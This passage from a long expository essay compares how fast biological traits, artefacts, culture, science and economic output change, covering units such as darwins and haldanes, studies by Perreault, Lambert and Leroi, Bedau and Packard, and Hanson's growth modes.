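Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the average sizes of the trait at the two dates, and $\Delta t$ is the time between them in millions of years. Philip Gingerich, a palaeontologist, later introduced the *haldane*, which is a change of one standard deviation per generation:

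$$h = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{s\,g}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the trait within the population and $g$ is the number of generations. (Researchers usually take logarithms of the measurements first, which makes little difference to small changes.)

Suppose that the beaks of a bird species have an average depth of 9.00 mm with a standard deviation of 0.90 mm, and that ten years later the average is 9.45 mm. Ten years is 0.00001 million years, and ln(9.45/9.00) is 0.0488, so the rate is about 4,900 darwins. If the birds have a generation time of five years, the average has increased by half a standard deviation in two generations, which is a rate of 0.25 haldanes. If the generation time were one year, the rate would be 0.05 haldanes, but still about 4,900 darwins.

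In *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates*, Harmon, Pennell and colleagues (2021) consider the haldane more relevant to the genetic limits on evolution. Selection can only work with the variation a population has, and a 5% change is a much bigger step for a species whose members are nearly identical. Calculating a rate in darwins takes less information, because the darwin ignores variation and generations, but the result depends on the number of dimensions measured. If the whole beak grew by 5% in every direction, its volume would grow by about 16%, and the rate for volume would be three times the rate for depth.

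### Why rates fall over longer intervals

In either unit, a rate measured over ten years is almost never comparable with one measured over ten thousand. Harmon and colleagues find that measured rates of DNA evolution, trait evolution and the formation of new species are all highest over the shortest intervals.

Three traits that each change by 1% in a year can end up at different distances from where they started. One might grow every year. Another might take a random step up or down each year, so that its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. A third might move up and down but stay within about 1% of its starting value.

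| What the trait does | Rate over 1 year (darwins) | Over 100 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Random steps | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Movement within limits | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

On a log-log plot of rate against interval, these are straight lines with slopes of 0, −1/2 and −1.

A trait's rate of change is the same over any interval only if the trait grows steadily, and no animal can sustain that. An animal that weighed a gram and grew by 1% a year would outweigh the Sun in less than 8,000 years. Real traits reverse direction, and they stay within limits because a beak that is too big or too small for the available seeds is a handicap. Since the total change is limited however long the interval is, the measured rate falls as the interval grows.

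Measurement errors have the same effect. A species that hasn't changed at all can have an average size 1% higher in the second sample because the researcher happened to catch some larger animals. The calculated rate is then 10,000 darwins if the samples are a year apart and 1 darwin if they are 10,000 years apart, the same as in the bottom row of the table.

### How much of the fall is an artefact

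Recent changes, which people can measure over short intervals, show high rates of evolution. Harmon and colleagues doubt that this is because evolution is speeding up, since short intervals in the fossil record also give high rates, however long ago they occurred.

In 2024, the biologists O'Meara and Beaulieu tested how much of the pattern would remain if they removed any relationship between change and time. In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, they took five collections of published rates and split each rate into an amount of change and an interval. They then shuffled the amounts at random among the intervals and calculated new rates. A change measured in water fleas over one summer might now be divided by the 98 million years that separate two dinosaurs.

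The shuffling made little difference. In the largest collection, with 5,886 measurements of body size, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates. Curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% of that variation on average. Shuffling made more difference to the DNA data. The real body sizes also departed from the shuffled pattern over the longest intervals, presumably because the true changes were then large enough to outweigh the errors.

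O'Meara and Beaulieu conclude that measurement error produces nearly all of the pattern. Their test shows that a graph of rates against time contains very little information, but not that error is the reason. A trait that moved within narrow limits would give the same result, because its amount of change would also be unrelated to the interval. Harmon and colleagues had already warned that the lack of a relationship between change and time doesn't by itself reveal whether biology or bad measurement is responsible.

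De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reached a similar view from six collections of data. For 5,392 records of vertebrate body size, they found a slope of −1.02, meaning that the amount of change was mostly unrelated to the time available. A graph of rates has the same shape for 302 records of change within a single generation, mainly in fish, where the slope was −0.83 and not reliably different from −1. Those fish can't have evolved in that time, so the changes probably came from diet, growing conditions or the removal of some fish by fishing.

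De Lisle and Svensson also report that the spread of time intervals explains over 99% of the differences between the six collections in how strongly rate and time are related. However, this figure is based on only six data points, and it drops to 39% without the one for body size.

Some of the fall is surely real. Live Science's *How fast does evolution happen?* describes work on tropical lizards by evolutionary biologist James Stroud and colleagues, in which selection varied widely over years or generations but cancelled out over millions of years. Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution?*, treats the slope of −1 in fossils as a real feature of evolution, with changes over a hundred years as large as changes over a hundred thousand. On his account, the slope moves towards −1/2 over still longer periods, as it would for a random walk. De Lisle and Svensson tested a version with three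 separate time ranges on the body-size data and got slopes of −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, which don't match his values well.

The cause of the fall in measured rates over longer intervals matters less when culture and biology are compared over the same interval, because the interval cancels out and the ratio of the two rates equals the ratio of the two amounts of change. Measurement errors don't cancel, and they matter most over short intervals, when little has changed.

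### Arrowheads against animals

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012) made this comparison using several hundred measurements each of cultural and biological change. He gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster. People can improve a tool on purpose before passing it on, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they are useful. People can also learn from anyone, including others their own age, so an idea can spread within a generation, like an infection.

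He also gives reasons for doubt. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used small stone blades for more than 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same steps for nearly 700. Communities sometimes punish people who break with custom. Galápagos finches, by contrast, change measurably from one year to the next.

Perreault collected 573 rates from the archaeological literature, all for one-dimensional measurements such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of cooking pots and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates for animals, from living populations and fossils, leaving out laboratory experiments and populations disturbed by humans. He used darwins because archaeologists often don't publish standard deviations and it is unclear what would count as a generation for pots.

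The simple average rate of change was 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals. These averages mean little because they mix very different time intervals and are strongly influenced by a few extreme cases. The fastest-changing artefacts, iron and steel arrowheads from Saskatchewan, reached 614,969 darwins, about twice the highest rate for any animal.

To compare like with like, Perreault fitted a *mixed model*. This is a regression that allows for the fact that some studies contributed dozens of rates and others only one. The fitted lines are

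$$\ln r_{\text{artefacts}} = 1.71 - 0.599 \ln t$$

$$\ln r_{\text{animals}} = -1.38 - 0.793 \ln t$$

where $r$ is the rate in darwins and $t$ is the interval in millions of years. Both rates fall as the interval grows, but the rate for animals falls faster.

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Ratio | Typical change in animals | Typical change in artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
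| 1 year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 100 years | about 380 | about 1,390 | 3.7 | 4% | 15% |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 | 6% | 42% |

Perreault gives the rates for one year and 1,000 years, and the middle row is calculated from his lines. The two lines meet at an interval of about six weeks, where the typical change is 1% in both. At longer intervals, the ratio of the two rates grows roughly as 1.5 × *y*^0.19, where *y* is the interval in years. If this trend held over a million years, artefacts would change 22 times as fast, but archaeologists have no series of pots that long.

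How much faster culture changes therefore depends on the interval, even with one dataset, one unit and one statistical model. The ratio at 1,000 years reflects how much changes accumulate. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the typical change in an animal trait is only about four times as large over an interval 1,000 times longer, while the change in an artefact is about 16 times as large, because changes in animal traits tend to reverse more than changes in artefacts do.

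The 1,000-year comparison is also more reliable. Suppose an archaeologist measures 50 pottery fragments from each of two dates, and thickness varies by 20% from pot to pot. The two averages would typically differ by 3 or 4% even if the potters had changed nothing. That is more than the 2.2% change the model gives for a year, so sampling error could easily explain culture's small advantage over short intervals, but it could hardly explain the 42% change over 1,000 years.

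The animal data fall into two clusters, with living populations measured over short intervals and fossils over long ones. To check that this split didn't create the result, Perreault repeated the analysis without the fossils, which left 283 rates for animals. The gap then widened faster as the interval grew. The new coefficients imply a ratio of about 1.1 at one year and 7.7 at 1,000 years, though they are much less certain than the original ones.

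He also found that older artefacts changed more slowly. On his fitted line, artefacts from 100 years ago changed about three times as fast as those from 10,000 years ago. At least part of this apparent acceleration of technology in the archaeological record may come from how archaeologists measure change. They can date recent objects more precisely, so they tend to measure them over shorter intervals, and shorter intervals give higher rates.

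Some biases work in the other direction. When a style of pottery changes abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the potters changed their habits or other people moved in. Perreault used only series that the original researchers considered continuous, so he probably missed some of the fastest cultural changes. And some of the quickest changes in animals may not be genetic, since a well-fed animal can grow larger without any evolution.

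Other biases probably exaggerate the speed of culture. Most of the artefacts come from North America, and archaeologists measured some of them, such as nineteenth-century window glass, because their thickness changed regularly enough to date a site. Window glass that had stayed the same for a century would have been useless for dating and might never have been included in the sample. O'Meara and Beaulieu point out that biologists also look for short-term evolution where they expect to find it, so it isn't clear whether the rates for culture or for biology are exaggerated more.

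### Change per generation

To compare culture with evolution in a species that breeds as slowly as humans, Perreault then recalculated both sets of rates as change per generation, assuming a human generation of 20 years. He again left out the fossils, because nobody has good estimates of their generation times. Artefacts changed faster per generation over every interval, including intervals shorter than a human generation.

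His coefficients put the ratio at about 35 for an interval of one year and about 42 for 1,000 years. The difference deserves little weight. The published standard error for the change in slope is larger than the estimate, but the same table marks the estimate as highly significant, so there is probably a misprint.

Most of the jump from 1.1 to 35 comes from the assumption about generations. A pottery trait that changes by 2.2% in a year changes by 44% in a 20-year generation if one simply multiplies, whereas the rate for a moth that breeds every year stays the same. The calculation supports Perreault's conclusion that culture lets a large, long-lived animal adapt on timescales that otherwise only short-lived animals can manage, but it doesn't measure inventiveness.

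### Songs, novels and cars

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that modern culture changes about as fast as many animal populations. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* gives the size of their four collections:

- 17,094 songs that entered the American Hot 100 chart between 1960 and 2010;
- 2,210 models of car that Americans could buy from 1950 to 2010;
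- 2,203 nineteenth-century novels from America, Ireland and England, dating from 1840 to 1890;
- 170,577 clinical articles that appeared in the *British Medical Journal* between 1960 and 2008.

Lambert and colleagues treated each collection as a population whose members come and go. Each song counted once, however many copies it sold. According to Cosmos, they justified the analogy by noting that nobody writes a song or a paper from nothing, and that creators often combine features of earlier works. They tracked dozens of traits in each population, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power and wheelbase in cars, and the share of a novel devoted to the English aristocracy or to grief.

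The animal data for comparison came from long-running studies of more than 300,000 wild animals, including Darwin's finches, scarlet tiger moths, peppered moths and a species of land snail. Measured in haldanes, the cultural and animal rates were broadly similar.

They also found that many of the cultural traits moved up and down from year to year but tended to return to an average, which itself shifted slowly. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion when listeners have had too much of it, then sounds fresh again a few years later. Leroi thinks that people like things to be somewhat new but mostly familiar, so producers who want to sell songs or cars don't stray far from what already exists. Many cultural traits would then change a lot over a year but little over 50, like the trait in the bottom row of the first table.

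This seems to contradict Perreault, whose lines predict that artefacts change about three times as fast as animals over 50 years. The choice of animals partly explains the discrepancy. Biologists had picked these populations because they hoped to watch evolution happen, and Lambert and colleagues regarded their rates as close to the upper limit for animals. Perreault's 503 rates came from a much broader sample.

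The choice of unit may matter too. If the average beak size of a bird species and the average tempo of hit songs both increase by 2.5% in a year, they have the same rate in darwins. But if the standard deviation is 5% of the average for beak size and 25% for tempo, beak size has moved half a standard deviation and tempo only a tenth. With a generation of one year for both, beak size has changed five times as fast in haldanes. Popular songs vary widely, which lowers their rate of change in haldanes.

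Perreault raised a different objection in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020). The animals in the study breed about once a year. He thought culture should be compared with a species whose generations are as long as ours, and asked how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as humans. On that view, culture that evolves as fast as moths is already very fast, which agrees with his own result.

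Leroi accepted that even the slowest of the four collections changes faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison with short-lived animals by arguing that songs also have a generation time. If a song's offspring are the later songs it inspired, a generation takes roughly a year, allowing for writing, recording and release.

The two positions are compatible because they address different questions. Perreault's comparison of culture with what human genetic evolution could have done in the same time suits the question of whether culture helped humans cope with a changing climate. Testing whether selection works faster among songs than among moths requires the generation time of songs. Leroi's estimate of that time, one year, is the weaker part of his case. He says musicians can return to the know-how of guitar rock, so the parents of a new song may include one from last year and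 another from 1965. If the average gap between parent and offspring songs were ten years, the same change would be ten times as fast in haldanes.

Lambert and colleagues were also limited to the collections they could get. These included no data on computers or mobile phones, which most people have in mind when they say that culture moves fast. Leroi told Inside Science that computers would almost certainly evolve very fast compared with animals. The result therefore applies to songs, novels, cars and medical topics, and shouldn't be extended to technology in general.

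### What a trait leaves out

These rates include all change, whether or not it was an improvement. Perreault used absolute values, so if a type of pot got 5% thicker in one century and 5% thinner in the next, it contributes two positive rates even though its thickness ends up almost where it started. He didn't try to separate traits that affect how well an artefact works from traits that drift, because archaeologists find that hard to do. Thinner pots may heat food faster, but longer daggers may just have been the fashion, like the outline of a violin.

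Converting these rates into bits doesn't solve the problem. If a trait's mean shifts by half a standard deviation and its spread stays the same, the new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.18 bits from the old one. This measures change from the starting point, whereas genetic information measures the difference from what would have happened without selection. To calculate the equivalent for dagger lengths, an archaeologist would have to know how much they would have changed if people had had no preference about length.

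The choice of trait also affects how much of the change in a technology the rate includes. Perreault's data include brass and iron arrowheads from Saskatchewan as separate series, each with a rate of change in length. The switch from one metal to the other doesn't appear in either series, although it may have mattered more to a hunter than a few millimetres of length. A researcher would have to count new technologies instead of measuring existing ones to include that switch.

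Thomas Talhelm, a behavioural scientist who commented on the 2020 study for Scientific American, thought the answer might depend entirely on what one counts as evolution or as a breakthrough. Computers are an extreme example. The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years for some four decades, while the keys on computer keyboards stayed about 19 mm apart. The transistor count changed at a rate of 347,000 darwins, which is higher than the rate for any animal in Perreault's sample and around 140 times what his line predicts for an artefact over 40 years.

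## Counting innovations

The switch from brass to iron arrowheads counts as a separate innovation even if the arrowheads stay the same length. Counting works for animals as well as tools, but the person counting has to decide where one innovation ends and the next begins.

Biologists estimate that eyes evolved independently at least 40 times, so "the eye" could count as one innovation or at least 40. Each of those eyes also evolved gradually. *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (Dan-Erik Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, 1994) describes how a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could turn into the eye of a fish through small changes that each improve vision. The paper illustrates the sequence with eight stages but counts 1,829 steps, because it defines a step as a 1% change in some measurement. The total change is 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or a factor of about 80 million. With steps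 of 5% the same eye would take 373 steps, and with steps of 10%, 191.

How finely innovations are divided would matter less if everyone divided biological and cultural ones equally finely, but people usually know more about the history of inventions and so split them into more parts. Someone who counts the eye as one innovation but counts the camera's lens, shutter, film and autofocus separately makes culture look four times as inventive, even before considering any dates.

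Innovations also differ in importance, but a simple count treats them all equally. Bedau (2004), in *Artificial life illuminates human hyper-creativity*, distinguishes composing the first fugue, which gave later composers a new kind of music to write, from composing another one.

### Innovations that last

Mark Bedau, a philosopher, and Norman Packard, a physicist, wanted to count only innovations that prove useful. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, define *evolutionary activity* as the rate at which a population absorbs useful genetic innovations. They can't observe usefulness directly, so they infer it from how long an innovation lasts. The version in Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, works as follows:

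1. Choose the components to count, such as genotypes or families of species.
2. Give each component a counter that goes up by one for every unit of time the component exists. The counter's value is the component's activity.
3. Build a neutral model, which has the same births, deaths and mutation rate as the real system but chooses at random who reproduces and who dies.
4. Compare the two sets of activity values. Low values are more common in the neutral model and high values in the real system, so the threshold is the value at which they are equally common.
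5. Treat new components that reach the threshold as adaptive innovations.

The statistic for step 5 is *new activity*, which adds up the activity of the components in a narrow window around the threshold and divides by the number of components in existence:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the activity of component $i$ at time $t$, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the edges of the window, and $D(t)$ is the number of components, or *diversity*. If three genotypes have existed for 2, 5 and 9 time steps and the window runs from 4 to 6, only the middle one counts, so new activity is 5/3, or about 1.7.

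Bedau and his co-authors applied this to Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which simple agents fight, trade and mate. In one run the threshold was about 210,000 time steps. They also used two fossil datasets covering the period since the start of the Cambrian, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals.

| System | Diversity | New activity | Average activity |
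|---|---|---|---|
| Echo with very low or very high mutation | bounded | zero | zero |
| Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction | bounded | positive | bounded |
| Fossil families | growing | positive | bounded |

(For Echo, the activity columns show what remains after subtracting the neutral model.)

Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997) compared the fossil record with two artificial systems. They concluded that adaptive innovation in the fossil record grows without limit, and that the artificial system Echo lacks whatever causes this. In 2004 Bedau wrote that no artificial system had yet matched living things on this test, but at least one later simulation passed it.

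The fossil half of the comparison is weak because it has no neutral model. Bedau and colleagues assume that any family in the fossil record must have been well adapted, since badly adapted ones would have died out before leaving a trace. But if families split and died out entirely at random, with slightly more splits than extinctions, new families would keep appearing and their number would keep growing. This process would land in the bottom row of the table even though no family was better than any other. The number of known families also grows towards the present partly because recent rocks have left more fossils to study, a bias known as the "pull of the present".

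New activity also doesn't measure speed. If $r$ components cross the threshold $a'$ in each unit of time, and the window is $w$ units wide, new activity is roughly $r\,w\,a'/D$. Two systems that produce lasting innovations at the same rate can therefore have very different scores if their thresholds or diversities differ. Changing the unit of time also changes the score. For example, measuring the ages of fossil families in half-millions of years instead of millions would double their new activity. The method can sort systems into kinds, but it can't show that one innovates ten times as fast as another.

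### Patents and their descendants

Skusa and Bedau (2003), in *Towards a Comparison of Evolutionary Creativity in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, proposed extending the method to culture, which requires a cultural equivalent of a fossil family. Bedau and Packard later worked with patents. An American patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so one can treat it as their offspring. Reed Artificial Life Lab's *Evolution of Technology* compares the patent record to an almost complete fossil record.

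In *Darwinian evolution of culture as reflected in patent records*, Buchanan, Packard and Bedau analysed more than three million US patents from 1976 to 2009. They defined a patent's activity as the number of citations it had received. In their neutral model, each patent cited as many earlier patents as its real counterpart did, but the cited patents were chosen at random.

The most cited real patents received well over a thousand citations each, orders of magnitude more than any in the neutral model. As a rough check, if citations were distributed at random among three million patents, with an average of 12 each, the most cited patent would probably have about 33. The ten most cited real patents all concerned ink-jet printing, stents (tubes that hold blood vessels open) or PCR (a method for copying DNA).

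Buchanan and colleagues take this as convincing evidence of Darwinian evolution, in which useful patents have more descendants. It rules out random citation, but few people would expect inventors to cite at random. Inventors may cite a patent because other patents cite it, so a small early lead in citations can become enormous whatever the patent contains. Violin makers who copied the outlines of famous instruments produced a similar pattern without improving the sound. A better neutral model would have inventors copy citations from other patents.

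Buchanan and colleagues did test for several other biases. The number of citations per patent had risen threefold, so they gave later citations less weight. Canon owned most of the ink-jet patents and often cited its own earlier work. When they counted each citation within the same company as a quarter of a citation, the ink-jet patents fell sharply in the ranking, and only one stayed in the top ten.

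Buchanan and colleagues also looked for "door-opening" inventions, which lead to many different kinds of later invention. Patent offices sort inventions into categories with five levels of detail, so one can measure how far apart two patents are. They gave a citation from the same narrow category a weight of 2 and one from an entirely different field a weight of 33. They report that ink-jet printing, PCR and stents still ranked highly. However, their top 20 under this weighting includes a patent for packaging pot plants and none for stents.

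Patents also sometimes cite inventions they did not build on. In 2002 a five-year-old boy received a US patent for a method of swinging on a swing. Eleven patents had cited it by 2018, including several about proteins that bind to DNA. Patent examiners had added many of the citations.

None of this gives a ratio between the speeds of culture and biology, because fossil families accumulate activity by surviving and patents accumulate it by being cited. Using survival for both wouldn't help, because patents never drop out of the record. The number of patents can only grow, so technology would pass the diversity test for unlimited innovation even if every patent were worthless.

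### Steps in making a stone tool

Stone tools provide a much longer record than patents. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) measured the complexity of stone tools by counting the *procedural units* needed to make them, which are distinct steps such as preparing an edge or striking off a flake. They applied this same unit to 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites, from the earliest known tools onwards.

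The researchers also needed a baseline, because an individual can invent a simple tool without learning from earlier generations. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) describes three sources for it: the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, experiments in which beginners made stone tools, and experiments in which people struck flakes at random. The sequences from these sources had up to six steps.

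| Period | Longest sequence | Steps above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 4 | 0 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 7 | 1 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 18 | 12 |

Paige and Perreault infer that *cumulative culture*, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones passed on, probably began about 600,000 years ago. Researchers who study open-ended evolution have had only genetic evolution to learn from, and Borg, Buskell and colleagues had already suggested culture as a second case in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022). The stone tools seem to fit that suggestion well, since they stayed within narrow limits for over two million years and then exceeded them.

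The longest toolmaking sequence grew by three steps in the 1.2 million years before 600,000 years ago and by 11 in at most 600,000 years afterward, which is at least seven times as fast. If we measure growth in proportion to the starting length, the rate rose only about fourfold. If we count only steps above the baseline, the sequence gained one step in the earlier period and 11 more in the later one, so the rate rose 22-fold. Measured rates fall over longer intervals, but the two periods are of similar length, so this effect can't explain much of the increase.

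The longest sequence is not a very reliable statistic, though. With 62 sequences spread over 3.3 million years, a single unusual site can raise the maximum, and a period with more sites is more likely to include one. Wood, skin and fibre have mostly rotted away, so early toolmakers may also have had complicated techniques that left no trace.

More steps also don't always mean a better tool. Finding a way to make the same blade in 10 steps instead of 18 would be a valuable innovation, but the measure would count it as a decline. The baseline does show how much people could have achieved without building on the past, which the patent studies don't.

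### Whether science is slowing down

Researchers have used two main measures to argue that science is becoming less productive. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the result}}{\text{number of researchers}}$$

where they estimate the number of researchers from spending on research and the wages of skilled workers. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by about 35% a year for decades, but keeping up that growth took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by a factor of 18. They found falls in farming and medicine too, and for the American economy as a whole, research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

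Progress in chips became more expensive over that period but did not slow down. In Yudkowsky's terms, resources grew while the slope of the search space or the efficiency of the search declined, and the calculation can't separate slope from efficiency. It also compares all of the chip industry's research with only one of its results, although some researchers were working on speed, reliability or power consumption.

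The fall also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose 100 researchers double the number of transistors on a chip from 1,000 to 2,000, and 1,800 researchers later double it from one billion to two billion. The second doubling takes 18 times as many people, but each researcher adds about 556,000 transistors instead of ten. Percentages suit Bloom and colleagues' question of whether steady economic growth can continue without ever more researchers. But it isn't obvious that every doubling should get equal weight in a count of innovations. Thomas Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity in whole economies has tended to rise by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. If so, a falling growth rate doesn't show that ideas are running out.

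The other measure uses citations. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used an index that distinguishes work that replaces its predecessors from work that builds on them:

$$CD = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only its references. If these are 6, 2 and 12, the score is 4/20, or 0.2. The score is 1 if all these later papers cite the paper but none of its references, and −1 if they all cite both.

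Park and colleagues calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using citations from the first five years after publication. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. But the number of highly disruptive papers published each year, which is one way to measure the speed of science, stayed about the same. The average fell because scientists published many more papers that were less disruptive.

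Even the fall in the average is disputed. If a database lists no references for a paper, $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues found many such papers, especially among older ones, and attributed the reported decline to them. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remained when they used their critics' data and exclusions.

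Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2024) raise a different objection in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Reference lists have grown longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a given paper and one of its sources, which lowers the index even if scientists are as original as ever. This objection seems harder to answer because it concerns how people cite rather than missing data. We therefore can't tell from the index alone whether discoveries have become less original.

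### Milestones from the first cell to the computer

Lists of milestones seem to show that innovation has sped up enormously. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) plotted events from the origin of life to the personal computer. On logarithmic scales, the time between successive events fell in almost a straight line, from more than a billion years to a few decades.

Kurzweil chose the events himself. Between the Cambrian period and the first tools, his list includes mammals, primates, apes, the human family and the genus *Homo*. Each group is part of the one before it, so the list follows a single branch of the tree of life in more detail as it approaches humans. A list that ended with honeybees would include different groups, and its recent events would fall at different times.

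The five dramatic events in the fossil record that Hanson cited against Yudkowsky show no such steady acceleration. The gaps between them are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years, followed by 0.6 billion years with no further event.

Giving more detail about recent times is enough to produce Kurzweil's line. Suppose someone always lists three events for each factor of ten in time before the present. The period from 4 billion years ago to 40 years ago covers eight factors of ten, so the list has 24 events. Three of them fall in the first 3.6 billion years and three in the last 360 years of that period, so the rate appears to rise ten-million-fold. The rise would be the same whatever had happened. Someone who made a list in the same way in 1700 would have found the same acceleration, ending in 1700.

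Kurzweil answered the charge of bias by plotting 15 lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They showed the same trend, so he probably didn't choose his events to fit the line. But the compilers all know more about recent history, so they will all list too many recent events, and agreement among them can't correct that. Lists written centuries apart would be a better test, because one could check whether later authors still included the events that earlier authors had thought important in their own times.

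The essay *on the origins of creativity* argues that deep novelty is a fact about the people describing a change, because it depends on the contrasts they have learned to draw. That is too strong for some cases, because whether cells have a nucleus and how many steps it takes to make a stone tool don't depend on who is describing them. But whether the nucleus and the personal computer should each count as one milestone depends on who makes the list.

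The same kind of evidence can support the opposite trend. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. By his count, the rate of innovation per person peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. World population more than quadrupled between then and 2005, so the number of innovations per year could have quadrupled without raising his rate.

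## Growth of population and output

A better plough, a new breed of wheat and a cheaper transistor all let people produce more, so an economist can measure each by how much it raises total output. This avoids having to decide whether the nucleus and the personal computer each count as one milestone. In the 2008 dispute, Hanson relied on a series of this kind that covers two million years.

### Hanson's growth modes

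*World product* is the estimated total output of all human economies in a year. Statistics good enough to calculate it go back only a century or two. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) combines two kinds of estimate to go back further. From 10,000 BC onwards, Hanson used the figures in De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which are estimated population multiplied by estimated income per head. For earlier times he used population alone, since nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. He put the population at about 10,000 in 2 million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC.

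Hanson then looked for a few exponential curves, each with a fixed doubling time, that would add up to this series. The slowest curve dominates at first, until a faster one overtakes it. Four curves gave an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning and seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

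In the version he preferred, Hanson dropped that curve and joined each old mode of growth, $x$, to the new one, $y$, with the formula

$$C = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

If $a$ is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger $a$ makes the change more abrupt, and an $a$ close to zero makes it very slow. The best fit had $a = 2.4$ for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson attributes the difference to the fact that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

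His later blog post *The Growth Groove Game* rounds the doubling times to a quarter of a million years for hunting, a thousand for farming and fifteen for industry. Dividing ln 2 by the doubling time gives the annual growth rate:

| Era | Doubling time | Growth per year | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 0.00028% | |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 0.069% | 250-fold |
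| Industry | 15 years | 4.6% | 67-fold |

At the hunters' rate, a population of 1,000 gains one member every 360 years. At the farmers' rate, it gains about seven every decade.

The figure for industry describes the late twentieth century rather than the whole industrial era. In De Long's estimates, world product doubled every 15 years between 1950 and 2000, but only every 25 years on average between 1800 and 2000. Hanson's preferred version gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years and treats the twentieth century as the middle of a long transition, which implies that growth should have kept accelerating. So far it hasn't, as world product had a doubling time of 19 years between 2000 and 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020).

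Hanson also placed an earlier series in front of the human ones. Since the Cambrian, the mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body mass to the power 2/3 has doubled about every 50 million. Together these give

$$\frac{1}{50} + \frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{70} = 0.0295$$

doublings per million years, so the largest brain has doubled about every 34 million years. Hunting then appears as a speed-up of about 150-fold over animal evolution.

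### When extra output turns into extra people

For most of history, world output grew because population grew, while income per head hardly changed. Malthus argued that when people produced more food, more of their children survived, until each person had no more to eat than before. If he was right, population can be used to estimate past levels of technology, although the estimate depends on how scarce land is.

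Suppose that output is

$$Y = A\,L^{1-b}\,T^{b}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is population, $T$ is the amount of land and $b$ is land's share in production. If $b$ is 1/3, doubling the number of farmers on the same land raises output by only 59%, so each has 21% less. Dividing by $L$ gives income per head:

$$y = A\left(\frac{T}{L}\right)^{b}$$

If income per head and land stay constant, $L$ must be proportional to $A^{1/b}$, and so

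$$g_L = \frac{g_A}{b}$$

where $g_L$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of population and technology. With $b = 1/3$, a 10% improvement in technology eventually allows 33% more people.

In the farming era, population grew at about 0.069% a year, doubling about every 1,000 years. Technology therefore grew at only about 0.023% a year, doubling about every 3,000 years. In De Long's figures, population rose 85-fold, from 5 million in 5000 BC to 425 million in AD 1500, which requires technology to improve by a factor of 4.4. If the area of farmland also grew tenfold, technology only had to double.

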